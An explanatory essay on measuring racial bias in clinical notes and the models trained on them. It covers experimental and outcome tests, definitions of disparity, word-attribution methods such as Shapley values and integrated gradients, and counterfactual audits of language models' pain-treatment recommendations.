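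Experiments can rule out differences between patients by holding everything except ethnicity constant. In *Ethnic bias amongst medical students in Aotearoa/New Zealand*, students read about one patient with heart disease and another with a mental illness. The researchers randomly described each patient as Māori or New Zealand European, changed the surname to match and kept everything else the same. They asked the students questions such as how likely the patient with heart disease was to refuse treatment and how reliable the information from the patient with a mental illness was. These judgements are close to those clinicians make when they call a patient "noncompliant" or a "poor historian".

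In *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, doctors saw Black and White actors who played patients with pain from advanced lung cancer. Whether the doctors favoured Black or White patients depended on the doctors' level of implicit bias, measured with a test of automatic associations. An average across all doctors can therefore hide unequal treatment, because some doctors may favour White patients while others favour Black patients.

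These experiments are valid only if people behave in them as they would at work, and if nothing else varies with the patient's apparent race. But a surname may also suggest social class, and two actors never play a part in exactly the same way. Each experiment also tests only the decision the researchers chose. To study the wording of notes, researchers could ask clinicians to write up the same consultation, with Black and White actors playing the patient.

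An outcome test instead uses what happens after real decisions. Suppose doctors order a scan when they think a patient is likely enough to have a blood clot. If they require a higher risk before scanning Black patients, the scans should find clots in a larger share of scanned Black patients than scanned White patients. But the same difference can appear when doctors use one threshold for both groups. Suppose they scan everyone whose risk is above 10%. Half of the scanned White patients have a risk of 12% and half have a risk of 20%, while half of the scanned Black patients have a risk of 12% and half have a risk of 40%. The scans will find clots in 16% of the scanned White patients and 26% of the scanned Black patients.

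*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reduces this problem by also considering how often each group receives the decision. If doctors scan Black patients less often and find clots in a larger share of those they scan, both findings suggest a higher threshold for scanning Black patients. If the two findings conflict, the test is inconclusive. If they agree, the result is guaranteed to be correct under an assumption about how risk is distributed in the two groups. The test needs no details about individual patients, but it does need accurate outcomes, and it can't measure how much discrimination there is.

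Hospitals could adapt this test to descriptions of behaviour by using pharmacy records to check how many of the patients whom staff called "noncompliant" had missed their medicines. If staff used the word more often for Black patients, but a smaller share of the Black patients they described this way had missed doses, that would suggest staff needed less evidence to use it for Black patients. The comparison would require pharmacy records to be equally complete for both groups.

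### Which differences are acceptable?

Even if researchers knew the size of every causal path, they would still have to decide which ones count as unfair. In the National Academies' 2003 report, a disparity is a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of healthcare that isn't due to access, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. Discrimination is the part of a disparity that results from clinicians' biases, prejudices, stereotyping and uncertainty.

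Suppose that White patients are 15 percentage points more likely than Black patients to receive a treatment. Five points come from differences in clinical need, four from insurance, three from how hospitals are run and three from clinicians' bias. Under the 2003 definitions, the difference is all 15 points, the disparity is the 6 points from hospital operations and bias, and discrimination is the 3 points from bias alone. The disparity leaves out the four points from insurance because its definition excludes differences in access.

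The National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024) prefers the word "inequities", meaning differences that are avoidable, unfair and affected by social, economic and environmental conditions. By that definition, the four points from insurance would presumably count too, for a total of ten. Adjusting for insurance, as many studies of stigmatizing language do, makes sense under the 2003 definition but may remove an inequity from the estimate under the 2024 one.

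Because this definition of discrimination includes uncertainty, a doctor can discriminate without disliking anyone. According to the 2003 report, doctors combine what they learn from a patient with what they expect of similar patients. If a doctor has more trouble understanding a Black patient's symptoms, the doctor will rely more on those expectations, and the treatment may fit the patient less well.

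The 2003 report counts a patient's choice as a preference only if the patient fully and accurately understood the options. The word "refused" in a note may therefore reflect either a preference or a poor explanation of the options. The report found that minority patients refused treatment slightly more often, but not often enough to fully explain the disparities in care.

Some researchers argue that race can't be a cause, because no experiment could change a person's race. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes randomly assigning a race to fictitious patients as a more clearly defined intervention. This can test the effect of a clinician's perception of race, but not the effects of living in a particular neighbourhood for a lifetime.

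VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend interpreting race regressions causally by imagining a change in something other than race, such as family income. We can then ask how much of the gap in asthma would remain if Black and White children had grown up with the same distribution of family incomes. Adjusting for adult income answers a different question, because it leaves in the effects of childhood poverty. Imagining such changes can help us decide what to change, though it doesn't show who is to blame for the gap.

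In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) offer a more explicit way to make this distinction for a model's inputs. They call a variable "resolving" if race (or another protected attribute) affects it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is Berkeley admissions, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts department choice as resolving will see no discrimination in its effect on admission rates, but someone who thinks the university steered women towards those departments will not accept it as resolving.

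They use "proxy" more narrowly than usual, to mean a variable that race affects and that, in our view, should not influence the prediction. This leads to two opposite default rules. Their skeptic viewpoint treats every path from race to the prediction as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while their benevolent viewpoint allows every path unless it passes through a proxy.

The benevolent rule would let a readmission model use the word "husband" unless someone had named it as a proxy. Under the skeptic rule, someone would first have to justify using it, for example as a sign of support at home. For clinical notes, a strict skeptic rule would require justifying thousands of words, while the benevolent rule would let through many weak cues that together reveal race.

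Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that statistics on race, features, outcomes and predictions cannot in general settle whether a model discriminates in their sense, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving. Two causal structures, one with discrimination and one without, can produce the same data. Some additional assumptions allow the data to distinguish them, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that these assumptions often fail when someone designs a predictor. More notes of the same kind won't necessarily help, but visitor logs, pharmacy records or an experiment might.

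The skeptic rule makes more sense when a model learns from past decisions about pain relief, because those decisions may already be biased and almost any word can act as a proxy for race. The benevolent rule is easier to defend when a model predicts something that doctors' opinions hardly affect, such as death within a month, though some of those deaths may have resulted from unequal care.

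## Which methods show what words drive a prediction?

Most of the coefficients quoted so far come from models that predict race, which no hospital would use on patients. To decide whether a word should influence a clinical model, such as one that predicts readmission or recommends pain relief, an auditor first needs to know which words affect that model's output. A word adds directly to a racial gap in the output only if its frequency differs between the groups and it affects the output.

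### Comparing the notes themselves

The simplest comparison is to count how often a word occurs in each group's notes and take the ratio. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows why this works badly, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby", an informative word, were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the uninformative word "April" ranked higher, at 7.4 times. Ratios for rare words vary a lot by chance, so rare words fill the top of the list. Subtracting the two rates instead fills it with common words such as "the" and "to".

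Their solution is to add some made-up counts to each group, in proportion to how common each word is overall, and then to divide the difference by its standard error. The made-up counts are called an informative prior, and they pull the estimates for rare words towards no difference. For one word:

δ = log[(y_B + a) / (n_B + A − y_B − a)] − log[(y_W + a) / (n_W + A − y_W − a)]

z ≈ δ / √(1/(y_B + a) + 1/(y_W + a))

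Here y is the word's count in notes on Black (B) or White (W) patients, n is the total number of words in those notes, a is the number of made-up occurrences of the word, and A is the total number of made-up words.

Suppose the notes on Black patients contain 1 million words and those on White patients contain 9 million. A rare word appears twice in Black patients' notes and three times in White patients' notes, so it is six times as common in Black patients' notes. "Htn" appears 2,600 and 18,000 times, so it is only 1.3 times as common. After adding a million made-up words to each group, z is 1.5 for the rare word and 9.2 for "htn". Chance alone seldom gives a z above 2, so only "htn" stays on the list.

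The formula treats every occurrence of a word as independent. This is a poor assumption for clinical notes, because staff copy text forward and one patient's notes can repeat a word hundreds of times. Counting the patients whose notes contain the word would be safer.

Monroe and colleagues also object to finding distinctive words by training a classifier to predict the group. This gets the process backwards, because senators' party affects their words. Likewise, patients' race affects the words in their nursing notes. A race classifier is right for measuring how much information about race the notes contain, but log-odds are better for describing how the notes differ between groups. Log-odds score each word separately, so "htn" and "hypertension" both appear on the list.

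A topic model compares subjects instead of words. It treats each note as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words:

P(word in note) = Σ (share of the note on topic k) × (probability of the word in topic k)

A topic model estimates the topics and each note's share of them from the text. Adam and colleagues fitted 200 topics to the Boston notes, using a version that lets the topic shares vary with race. A topic model can group "htn" and "hypertension" in one topic, which makes the results easier to read. But the researchers chose the topics' names after looking at the most probable words in each. With 95% confidence intervals, about ten of the 200 topics would seem to differ by race even if none did. Neither topic models nor log-odds involve the clinical model, so they can't show which words it uses.

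### Coefficients

A coefficient shows how a word affects the prediction when every other word stays the same, so it can mislead when words tend to appear together. Adam and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the training loss that grows with the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

Suppose that the notes on every patient with high blood pressure contain "htn" three times and "hypertension" twice, that other patients' notes contain neither, and that the best model adds 0.6 to the log-odds for patients with high blood pressure. It can do this with a coefficient of 0.20 on "htn" (3 × 0.20 = 0.6) or 0.30 on "hypertension" (2 × 0.30 = 0.6). The predictions are the same, but 0.20 incurs a smaller penalty, so the model uses only "htn" and gives "hypertension" a coefficient of zero. An L2 penalty, which is based on the squares of the coefficients,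 would give "htn" a coefficient of 0.14 and "hypertension" 0.09.

This may be why the ten strongest predictors that a patient was Black included "htn" but not "hypertension" in Boston, and both in New York. Another possible reason is that Boston's nurses preferred the abbreviation.

Coefficients also don't reflect how often a word occurs. "Mongolian" had a coefficient of 1.00 in Boston, but it can't affect many predictions if hardly any notes contain it. To account for this, *Explaining care need assessment surveys* multiplies each coefficient by the word's value in each text before combining the results across texts.

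### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a clinical model, they show how much each word moved one patient's score away from the average. Imagine revealing the words of a note to the model one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the expected score changes with each word. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

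φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of words, S is the set of words revealed before word i, and v(S) is the model's expected score given the words in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

The number of possible sets doubles with every extra word, so software normally has to estimate the result from a sample. But Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a simple formula for linear models whose inputs are independent:

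φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose a linear model recommends pain relief, and the word "difficult" has a coefficient of −0.40 and appears in the notes of 25% of patients. For a patient whose notes contain the word, its Shapley value is −0.40 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.30. For a patient whose notes don't, it is −0.40 × (0 − 0.25) = +0.10, so the absence of a word can raise a score.

If we average these values within each group and subtract, we get the word's contribution to the racial gap in scores:

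contribution to the gap = wᵢ × (average of xᵢ for Black patients − average of xᵢ for White patients)

If "difficult" has a coefficient of −0.40 and appears in the notes of 28% of Black women and 25% of White women, it contributes −0.40 × 0.03 = −0.012 to the gap in average log-odds between the two groups. Suppose that "husband" has a coefficient of +0.10 and appears in the notes of 15% of Black women and 32% of White women. It contributes 0.10 × (−0.17) = −0.017, so it widens the gap more than "difficult" does, although its coefficient is a quarter of the size. In a linear model, these contributions add up to the whole gap, so I think a list of them is the most useful list an auditor can make for that kind of model. It also includes the many words with small coefficients that a list of the largest coefficients would miss.

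When words are correlated, the result depends on how we fill in the words not yet revealed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The "interventional" version ignores the revealed words when filling in the missing ones, while the "observational" version uses what the revealed words imply about them.

Suppose a model has a coefficient of 0.30 on "htn" and zero on "hypertension". Both words are measured in standard deviations, their correlation is 0.8, and a patient is one standard deviation above average on both. The interventional values are 0.30 for "htn" and 0 for "hypertension". The observational values are averages over the two orders in which we can reveal the words. If we reveal "htn" first, it gets 0.30 and "hypertension" gets 0. If we reveal "hypertension" first, we expect "htn" to be 0.8 standard deviations above average,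 so "hypertension" gets 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and "htn" gets the other 0.06. The averages are 0.18 for "htn" and 0.12 for "hypertension", even though the model doesn't use "hypertension".

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on a national health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index still had a non-zero observational value, because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same approach could reveal when a model depends on a sensitive characteristic that its developers excluded, such as race. But a non-zero value for race would show only that the model's output is associated with race, and comparing the average scores of Black and White patients would show that more simply.

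The interventional version is better for finding the words that a particular model uses, but it tests the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a newborn's note that mentions the patient's husband.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network has no single coefficient for each word. The closest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Gradients fail when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input alone raised the output to 1. Similarly, if one mention of "sickle" pushes a risk score to its maximum, the gradient for that word will be about zero in a note that uses the word twice.

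Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, such as an input of all zeros, and moves to the real note in small steps. It adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the note, b is the baseline, F is the model's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the note. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The scores for all the inputs always add up to the difference between the outputs for the note and the baseline. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, so the software adds the scores within each list.

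Integrated gradients show how each word moved the output relative to a baseline the researcher chooses. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) warns that the scores can depend strongly on this choice and don't correspond naturally to units of meaning. The study deletes whole clauses about symptoms instead.

Reasonable methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. If a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the choice between these results as somewhat subjective.

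### Single words lose their phrase

Suppose that doctors give pain relief to 80% of patients overall, to 90% of those whose notes contain "difficult stick", and to 60% of those whom the notes describe as difficult. A model that counts single words fits these rates with coefficients of −0.98 on "difficult" and +1.79 on "stick". In a note that says only "difficult stick", the method will highlight "difficult" as a strong reason against pain relief. An auditor could easily take this for bias, although the whole phrase raises the log-odds of pain relief by 0.81.

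The real lists contain fragments of longer phrases. "Stick" was one of the three strongest predictors that a patient in Boston was Black, presumably because of "difficult stick". "Hugger" was in the top ten and probably comes from "Bair Hugger", a brand of warming blanket. Auditors should therefore add up the scores within a phrase and read some of the notes before they interpret any single word.

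### Deleting words

We can test a model directly by deleting words, but what we learn depends on whether we retrain it. If we delete a word from a note and run the same model again, we learn whether its output for that note depends on the word. If we delete the word from every note and train a new model, we learn whether the word contains information that the other words lack.

Deleting a word with and without retraining can give very different results. In the example with the L1 penalty, deleting "htn" from a note without retraining lowers the log-odds by 0.6. With retraining, "hypertension" replaces it with a coefficient of 0.30, and every prediction stays the same. An auditor who looked only at the retrained model would conclude that "htn" had never mattered. When Adam and colleagues deleted the fifty strongest predictors of race from the Boston nursing notes, other words similarly made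 up for much of the loss.

Deletion without retraining can miss important words too. Suppose a network raises a patient's risk score if the note contains either "htn" or "hypertension". When a note contains both, deleting only one leaves the score unchanged, so each word seems irrelevant even though deleting both would lower the score.

LIME, a popular method, reduces this problem by deleting many random sets of words from a note. It records the model's output each time, fits a linear regression to the results, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. But the edited notes can be nonsense. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) made 500 fragments of an invented note by removing random words. Their model, which predicts long hospital stays, still gave 86 of the fragments a probability above 0.75. One of these began "Patient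 a 65-year-old with type diabetes".

They consider this a fundamental flaw. I'm less sure, because a model that relies on a few words such as "diabetes" should give similar answers when those words remain. But the scores do partly describe how the model behaves on text that no nurse would write.

### Inserting a phrase

Insertion tests the effect of words that a note doesn't contain. Adam and colleagues took the phrase "Loving and caring, independent with cares" from a White patient's note and added it to a Black patient's note. SciBERT, which had classified both patients correctly, then changed its prediction for the Black patient to White.

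Since the rest of the excerpt stayed the same, the added text must have caused the change. One example proves that this can happen, but it doesn't show which of the added words mattered, or whether any other sentence from a White patient's note would have had the same effect. Adam and colleagues report such changes "in several instances" but don't give the number of attempts. Five changes in five attempts would be strong evidence of a general association, but five in 500 would not. A changed label also doesn't show how large the effect was. A fall in the probability that the patient is Black from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't. Because SciBERT was predicting race, the example also doesn't show that praise for a family would affect a clinical model.

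A better test would use several hundred notes on patients of both races. Researchers could add "loving and caring" to one copy of each note, "independent with cares" to another, and a neutral sentence such as "Mom called at noon" to a third, then record how much each addition changes the predicted probability. If praise changed the label of 30 notes out of 500 and the neutral sentence changed 25, most of the effect would come from adding any sentence at all. Language models that generate their answers need a further check, because their answers can change even when the note doesn't.

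### Are the scores faithful to the model?

An attribution is faithful if the words with high scores are the ones the model relies on. Researchers usually test this by deleting words and measuring how much the model's performance or predicted probability falls. The drop from removing the high-scoring words, called comprehensiveness, should be large, and the drop from keeping only those words, called sufficiency, should be small.

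Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested three models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC. They highlighted the tokens with the highest attention weights, which the models use to combine information from different parts of the text. One model, PLM-ICD, kept most of its precision when given only the 200 highlighted tokens (11–16% of the text), with a drop of 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for the full set of codes. But removing those tokens harmed it less than it harmed the other models, apparently because it could use similar information in the rest of the summary.

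Li and colleagues also compared the highlighted words with passages that medical professionals had marked as evidence in 150 summaries. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, PLM-ICD's tokens scored 8.8%, while passages chosen by Google's Gemini 2 Flash scored 37.3%. But Gemini's task was to find evidence for a code, not to identify the words PLM-ICD had used, so its explanations are more convincing but don't show how PLM-ICD made its predictions. Relying on such explanations in an audit for racial bias would be dangerous, because a sensible list of medical evidence would leave out "husband" even if the model had relied on that word to assign a diagnosis.

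Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, compared methods on 200 research articles that a model had classified as methodologically rigorous or not. They removed tokens in order of importance and measured the average change in probability. By this measure, Shapley values (0.222) and integrated gradients (0.225) were about equally faithful, but the correlation between their scores for individual tokens was only 0.37. An auditor can therefore get quite different lists of words from the two methods, so it makes sense to put more trust in words that rank high on both.

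They also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to work out the scores by choosing tokens to mask and looking at the results. It scored below 0.03. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would need to run the same test to find out.

Papers disagree about which method is best. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which included short patient descriptions for triage, LIME and two Shapley methods were more faithful than deleting one feature at a time. The model was more confident when it had only the highlighted words than when it had the full description, so the rest of the text had been lowering its confidence. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) favours integrated gradients and recommends against methods that treat the model as a black box, such as LIME and SHAP (a family of Shapley methods).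 It used clinical measurements over time instead of text, which might explain the disagreement. An auditor should probably test several methods on the model being audited instead of relying on a general ranking.

Miok and colleagues found that most words in long lists of important words have little effect on the prediction. For 20 discharge summaries, removing the one or two tokens that LIME ranked highest usually caused a sharp fall in the model's confidence, but removing more than three or four made little further difference. Many of the highlighted tokens were underscores, numbers or words such as "no" and "and". The researchers suggest working with phrases and medical concepts instead.

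Simply filtering out such tokens would be a mistake, because the model may use them, and "no" reverses the meaning of a symptom. Monroe and colleagues make a similar point about removing common words before an analysis, which would have removed "her" from their data on an abortion debate. In an audit of race, a list that contains only medical terms will look reassuring even if the model uses proxies for race.

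When a deletion test gives a strange result, the cause could be the unnatural text, the model or the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that separates the three. To get around this, an auditor could create a case with a known answer by adding a meaningless code word to some of the training notes, making the outcome depend on it, retraining the model and checking whether each method finds the word. Chen and colleagues did something similar with genetic data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and observational Shapley values found more of the 40 than interventional ones did.

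### Comparing a clinical model with a race model

Another approach is to train two models on the same inputs, one for the clinical task and one for race, and compare the features they rely on. Race could affect the clinical prediction through a feature that is important in both.

In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.5 million pathology reports from six American cancer registries. A neural network turned each report into 400 numerical features. The researchers used these features to train one model to predict which of 70 sites in the body the cancer came from, and another to predict the patient's race. They then ranked the features by importance in each model and looked for any in the top 50 of both.

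Twelve features were in both. Together they accounted for 40% of the total importance in the site model but 6.5% in the race model. When the researchers removed these features and retrained the site model, its accuracy fell by 0.07%. They concluded that the overlap was minimal and that racial information negligibly influenced the site predictions.

I don't think the results support such a strong conclusion. If the two top 50s were unrelated, we would expect them to share 50 × 50 / 400 ≈ 6 features by chance, so 12 is about twice as many as expected. The small loss of accuracy shows that the site model didn't need these features, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't using the racial information in them. Removing features with 40% of the importance can only reduce accuracy so little if other features contain much the same information, as with "htn" and "hypertension". After the removal,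 the retrained models still shared four of their top 50 features. These four accounted for 6.6% of the importance in the race model, about the same as the original twelve.

The race model was also too weak to show reliably which features best reveal race. It was right 84% of the time, but 84.2% of the reports were about White patients, so it did no better than always answering "White". The site model's rate of finding the right cancer differed between racial groups by an average of about 52 percentage points across sites. Much of this gap is probably noise from very small groups, but removing the shared features changed it by less than one point.

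Shivanna and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They describe the removal as a stress test of one possible route for bias, and they acknowledge that racial information seems to be spread over many features. They also note that the 400 features are abstract numbers, so nobody can tell which words or phrases were removed. Pathology reports mostly describe tissue, so we could infer little about nursing notes from these results even if the race model had been better.

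The method would be more informative with a linear model of words, because an auditor could multiply each word's clinical coefficient by the difference in its frequency between the groups, as in the calculation for "husband". This would replace the search for overlap between two lists with an arbitrary cut-off.

### An audit in order

These methods work best in combination. I'd suggest this order:

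1. Write down what the model predicts and whose decisions produced the outcomes it learned from.
2. Train a race model on the same redacted notes and check that it does better than always guessing the largest group. If it doesn't, improve it before going on.
3. Use log-odds with an informative prior, counting patients instead of occurrences, to list the words that differ between the groups. Use a topic model to see which subjects they belong to.
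4. Score the words in the clinical model. For a linear model, calculate each word's contribution to the racial gap. For a neural network, compare the average scores for each race from integrated gradients and from a Shapley method. Keep the common words, and add up the scores within phrases.
5. Check the scores by deleting the top words and, separately, the same number of random words. Plant a code word to see whether the methods can find it.
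6. Group the words that can replace each other, such as "htn" and "hypertension". Delete each group as a whole, first without retraining and then with it.
7. Insert phrases into several hundred notes, with neutral sentences for comparison.
8. Read a sample of the passages that contain the most influential words, and compare them with records that don't depend on the writer, such as pharmacy data or visitor logs.

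The last step is essential because attribution finds influential words but doesn't show whether their signal is clinical or social. "Noncompliant" could have the same coefficient at two hospitals, and deleting it could have the same effect, even if staff at one use the word for anyone who misses doses and staff at the other use it more readily for Black patients.

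## Do current language models act on indirect racial cues?

Attribution methods are hard to apply to a large language model that writes out its answers, especially if the developer keeps the model's internals secret. Auditors therefore mostly test such models with counterfactual edits. They change one cue in a text, keep the rest the same and check whether the answer changes. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, for example, Young and Matthews (2026) described a 38-year-old with sudden pain in one side and changed only the patient's race and sex, using eight combinations that included a Black woman and a White man.

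### How much do answers change by chance?

A language model usually picks each word by chance, with likelier words picked more often. The noise floor is how often its answer changes when the input stays the same. Suppose that a model recommends a strong opioid for a certain patient with probability *p*. The chance that two runs disagree is:

2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability 0.9, two runs on the same prompt disagree 18% of the time. So an auditor who changes the patient's race and sees 18% of the answers change has no evidence of bias.

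A rate of change no higher than the noise floor doesn't rule out bias either. Suppose that, for the same case, the model recommends the opioid in 50% of runs if the patient is White and 90% if the patient is Black. A run with a White patient and a run with a Black patient will disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), but so will two runs with a White patient. The auditor can find the 40-point gap only by looking at the direction of the changes. The model recommends the opioid only for the Black patient in 45% of pairs and only for the White patient in 5%, whereas chance alone would make these two figures about equal.

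Noise floors can be high in practice. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled drugs. In their own tests, the small open model Ministral-3 14B changed its strong-opioid recommendation in 17.1% of repeated runs. Changing the patient's race or sex between runs raised the rate only to 18.8%.

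Auditors can reduce noise by comparing versions of the same case, because a broken thigh bone and a migraine get very different pain ratings whoever the patient is. They can also use the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices so that the same text should produce the same answer. With matching seeds, Ministral's recommendation changed between patients only 7.6% of the time. But matching seeds made almost no difference for half of the configurations that accepted a seed, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort.

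### How a test can create or hide a difference

When they signalled race by name in their own cases, Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex. The White men were named Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On a scale from 0 to 10, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only the name Greg Baker would have concluded that the model rated other groups' pain higher than White men's. Young and Matthews didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so it could be due to chance.

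The case must also require the model to make a judgment. In a pilot, the notes included the patient's own pain score, and the four models returned exactly that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A model that copies the score will appear unbiased even if it would show bias without one.

Testing many differences also produces false alarms, as with the 200 topics in the Boston notes. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,386 independent tests would produce about 69 false alarms. Auditors therefore need to correct for the number of tests, for example by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the differences they report.

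### Pain ratings and opioids

The larger of the two studies by Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in 24 configurations (a model with particular settings). The models answered six cases prepared by the researchers, and most also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a clinician-written dataset for measuring bias in pain treatment. The researchers compared seven groups with White men, stating race and sex in one condition and using names in the other. None of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

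This figure overstates the evidence, because 672 of the comparisons used only the six cases. With six cases, the p-value can't fall below 2/64, or about 0.03, however large the difference is, so these comparisons had almost no chance of surviving correction. The evidence comes from the other 714, and none of those survives even if we correct for them alone. The smallest uncorrected p-value among them was about 0.0007, and it would have needed to be below 0.00007 to survive.

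The researchers also calculated how large the differences could plausibly be, because differences can be large without being statistically significant. For pain ratings, 237 of the 238 Q-Pain differences were within a quarter of a point of zero, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. The limits were looser for how often the models offered an opioid. The researchers could rule out gaps above about 16 percentage points, but not always gaps of 10 points.

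Adam and colleagues cite research in which emergency doctors were about 30% less likely to prescribe pain relief to Black patients. In the Q-Pain cases, the models offered White men an opioid in at least 74% of answers, so a gap of the same relative size would be at least 22 percentage points, which the Q-Pain results rule out. The smaller study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

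Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction, applied separately within each configuration, type of cue and outcome. All six favoured Black patients and came from cases that stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Another of the six was a pain rating 0.15 points higher for Black men, from DeepSeek with reasoning off. This difference was almost as large when names were the cue (0.14 points), but it was not significant after the correction.

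The choice of model mattered far more. The share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for White men ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B, stored at different numerical precision and run on different software, differed by about 25 percentage points. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of the same model run with different settings.

### Names, labels, dialect and chat history

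The choice of cue can also change the conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race.

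The researchers signalled race by giving the user's name, stating the user's race, opening the prompt with earlier chats by a Black or White user, or rewriting the prompt in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

For each prompt, the researchers measured how much the cue changed the answer, then checked whether different cues for Black users changed the same answers in the same way. The effects of names and stated race agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but the effects of dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those of the other cues. The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled, since the effects of Black and White versions of the same type had a correlation of 0.98.

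In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues had clearly opposite effects, one favouring Black users and the other White users. An audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about 32% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, but an auditor who tests only names or only labels can't know whether the result would hold for other cues.

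One reason for the disagreement is that the models often don't infer race from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of prompts that stated the user was Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. The figure was 10% for dialect and below 2% for chat history.

A test that finds no effect of names may therefore show only that the model didn't associate the names with a race. When giving medical advice, LLaMA was 5 percentage points more likely to recommend a doctor if it guessed that the user was Black rather than White. If a name changes the guess from White to Black in 10% of cases, it will raise the chance of that recommendation by only about half a point, which is easy to miss. This could partly explain why Young and Matthews found so little effect from names, although they tested other models.

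Text can also change an answer without any sign that the model has inferred race. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models, by 4% to 8% depending on the task. It might still have used race, because the guess came from a separate question and a model's account of its own reasoning can be unfaithful. But rewriting the text in dialect also changed its grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The researchers also compared dialect with standard English rather than with a matching White version, so part of the effect could be a response to informal English in general.

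### What does stigmatizing language do?

*Artificial Intolerance* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain). Clinical experts wrote a neutral version of each case. The researchers then swapped in up to 21 passages that cast doubt on, blamed or disparaged the patient. For example, they changed a statement that the patient "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient "is insisting" the pain is 10/10.

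The models chose one of four options, scored from 0 (least treatment) to 100 (most). In the sickle cell case, the options ranged from the non-opioid painkiller ketorolac to a large dose of the strong opioid hydromorphone. Stigmatizing sentences shifted all nine models towards less treatment. One sentence was enough to change decisions, and more had a larger effect. Reasoning for longer before answering removed only part of the shift.

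The test results and vital signs stayed the same, but some of the edits changed other facts. In one pair, the patient's movement is limited by discomfort in the neutral version and by "poor effort" in the stigmatizing one. In another, a patient who "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed becomes one who "frequently overuses" it. A careful doctor might also respond to these differences. Other pairs keep the facts the same, such as one where both versions describe a patient who misses doses because of difficulty getting to the pharmacy. Separate results for pairs like these would show more clearly how much the tone matters.

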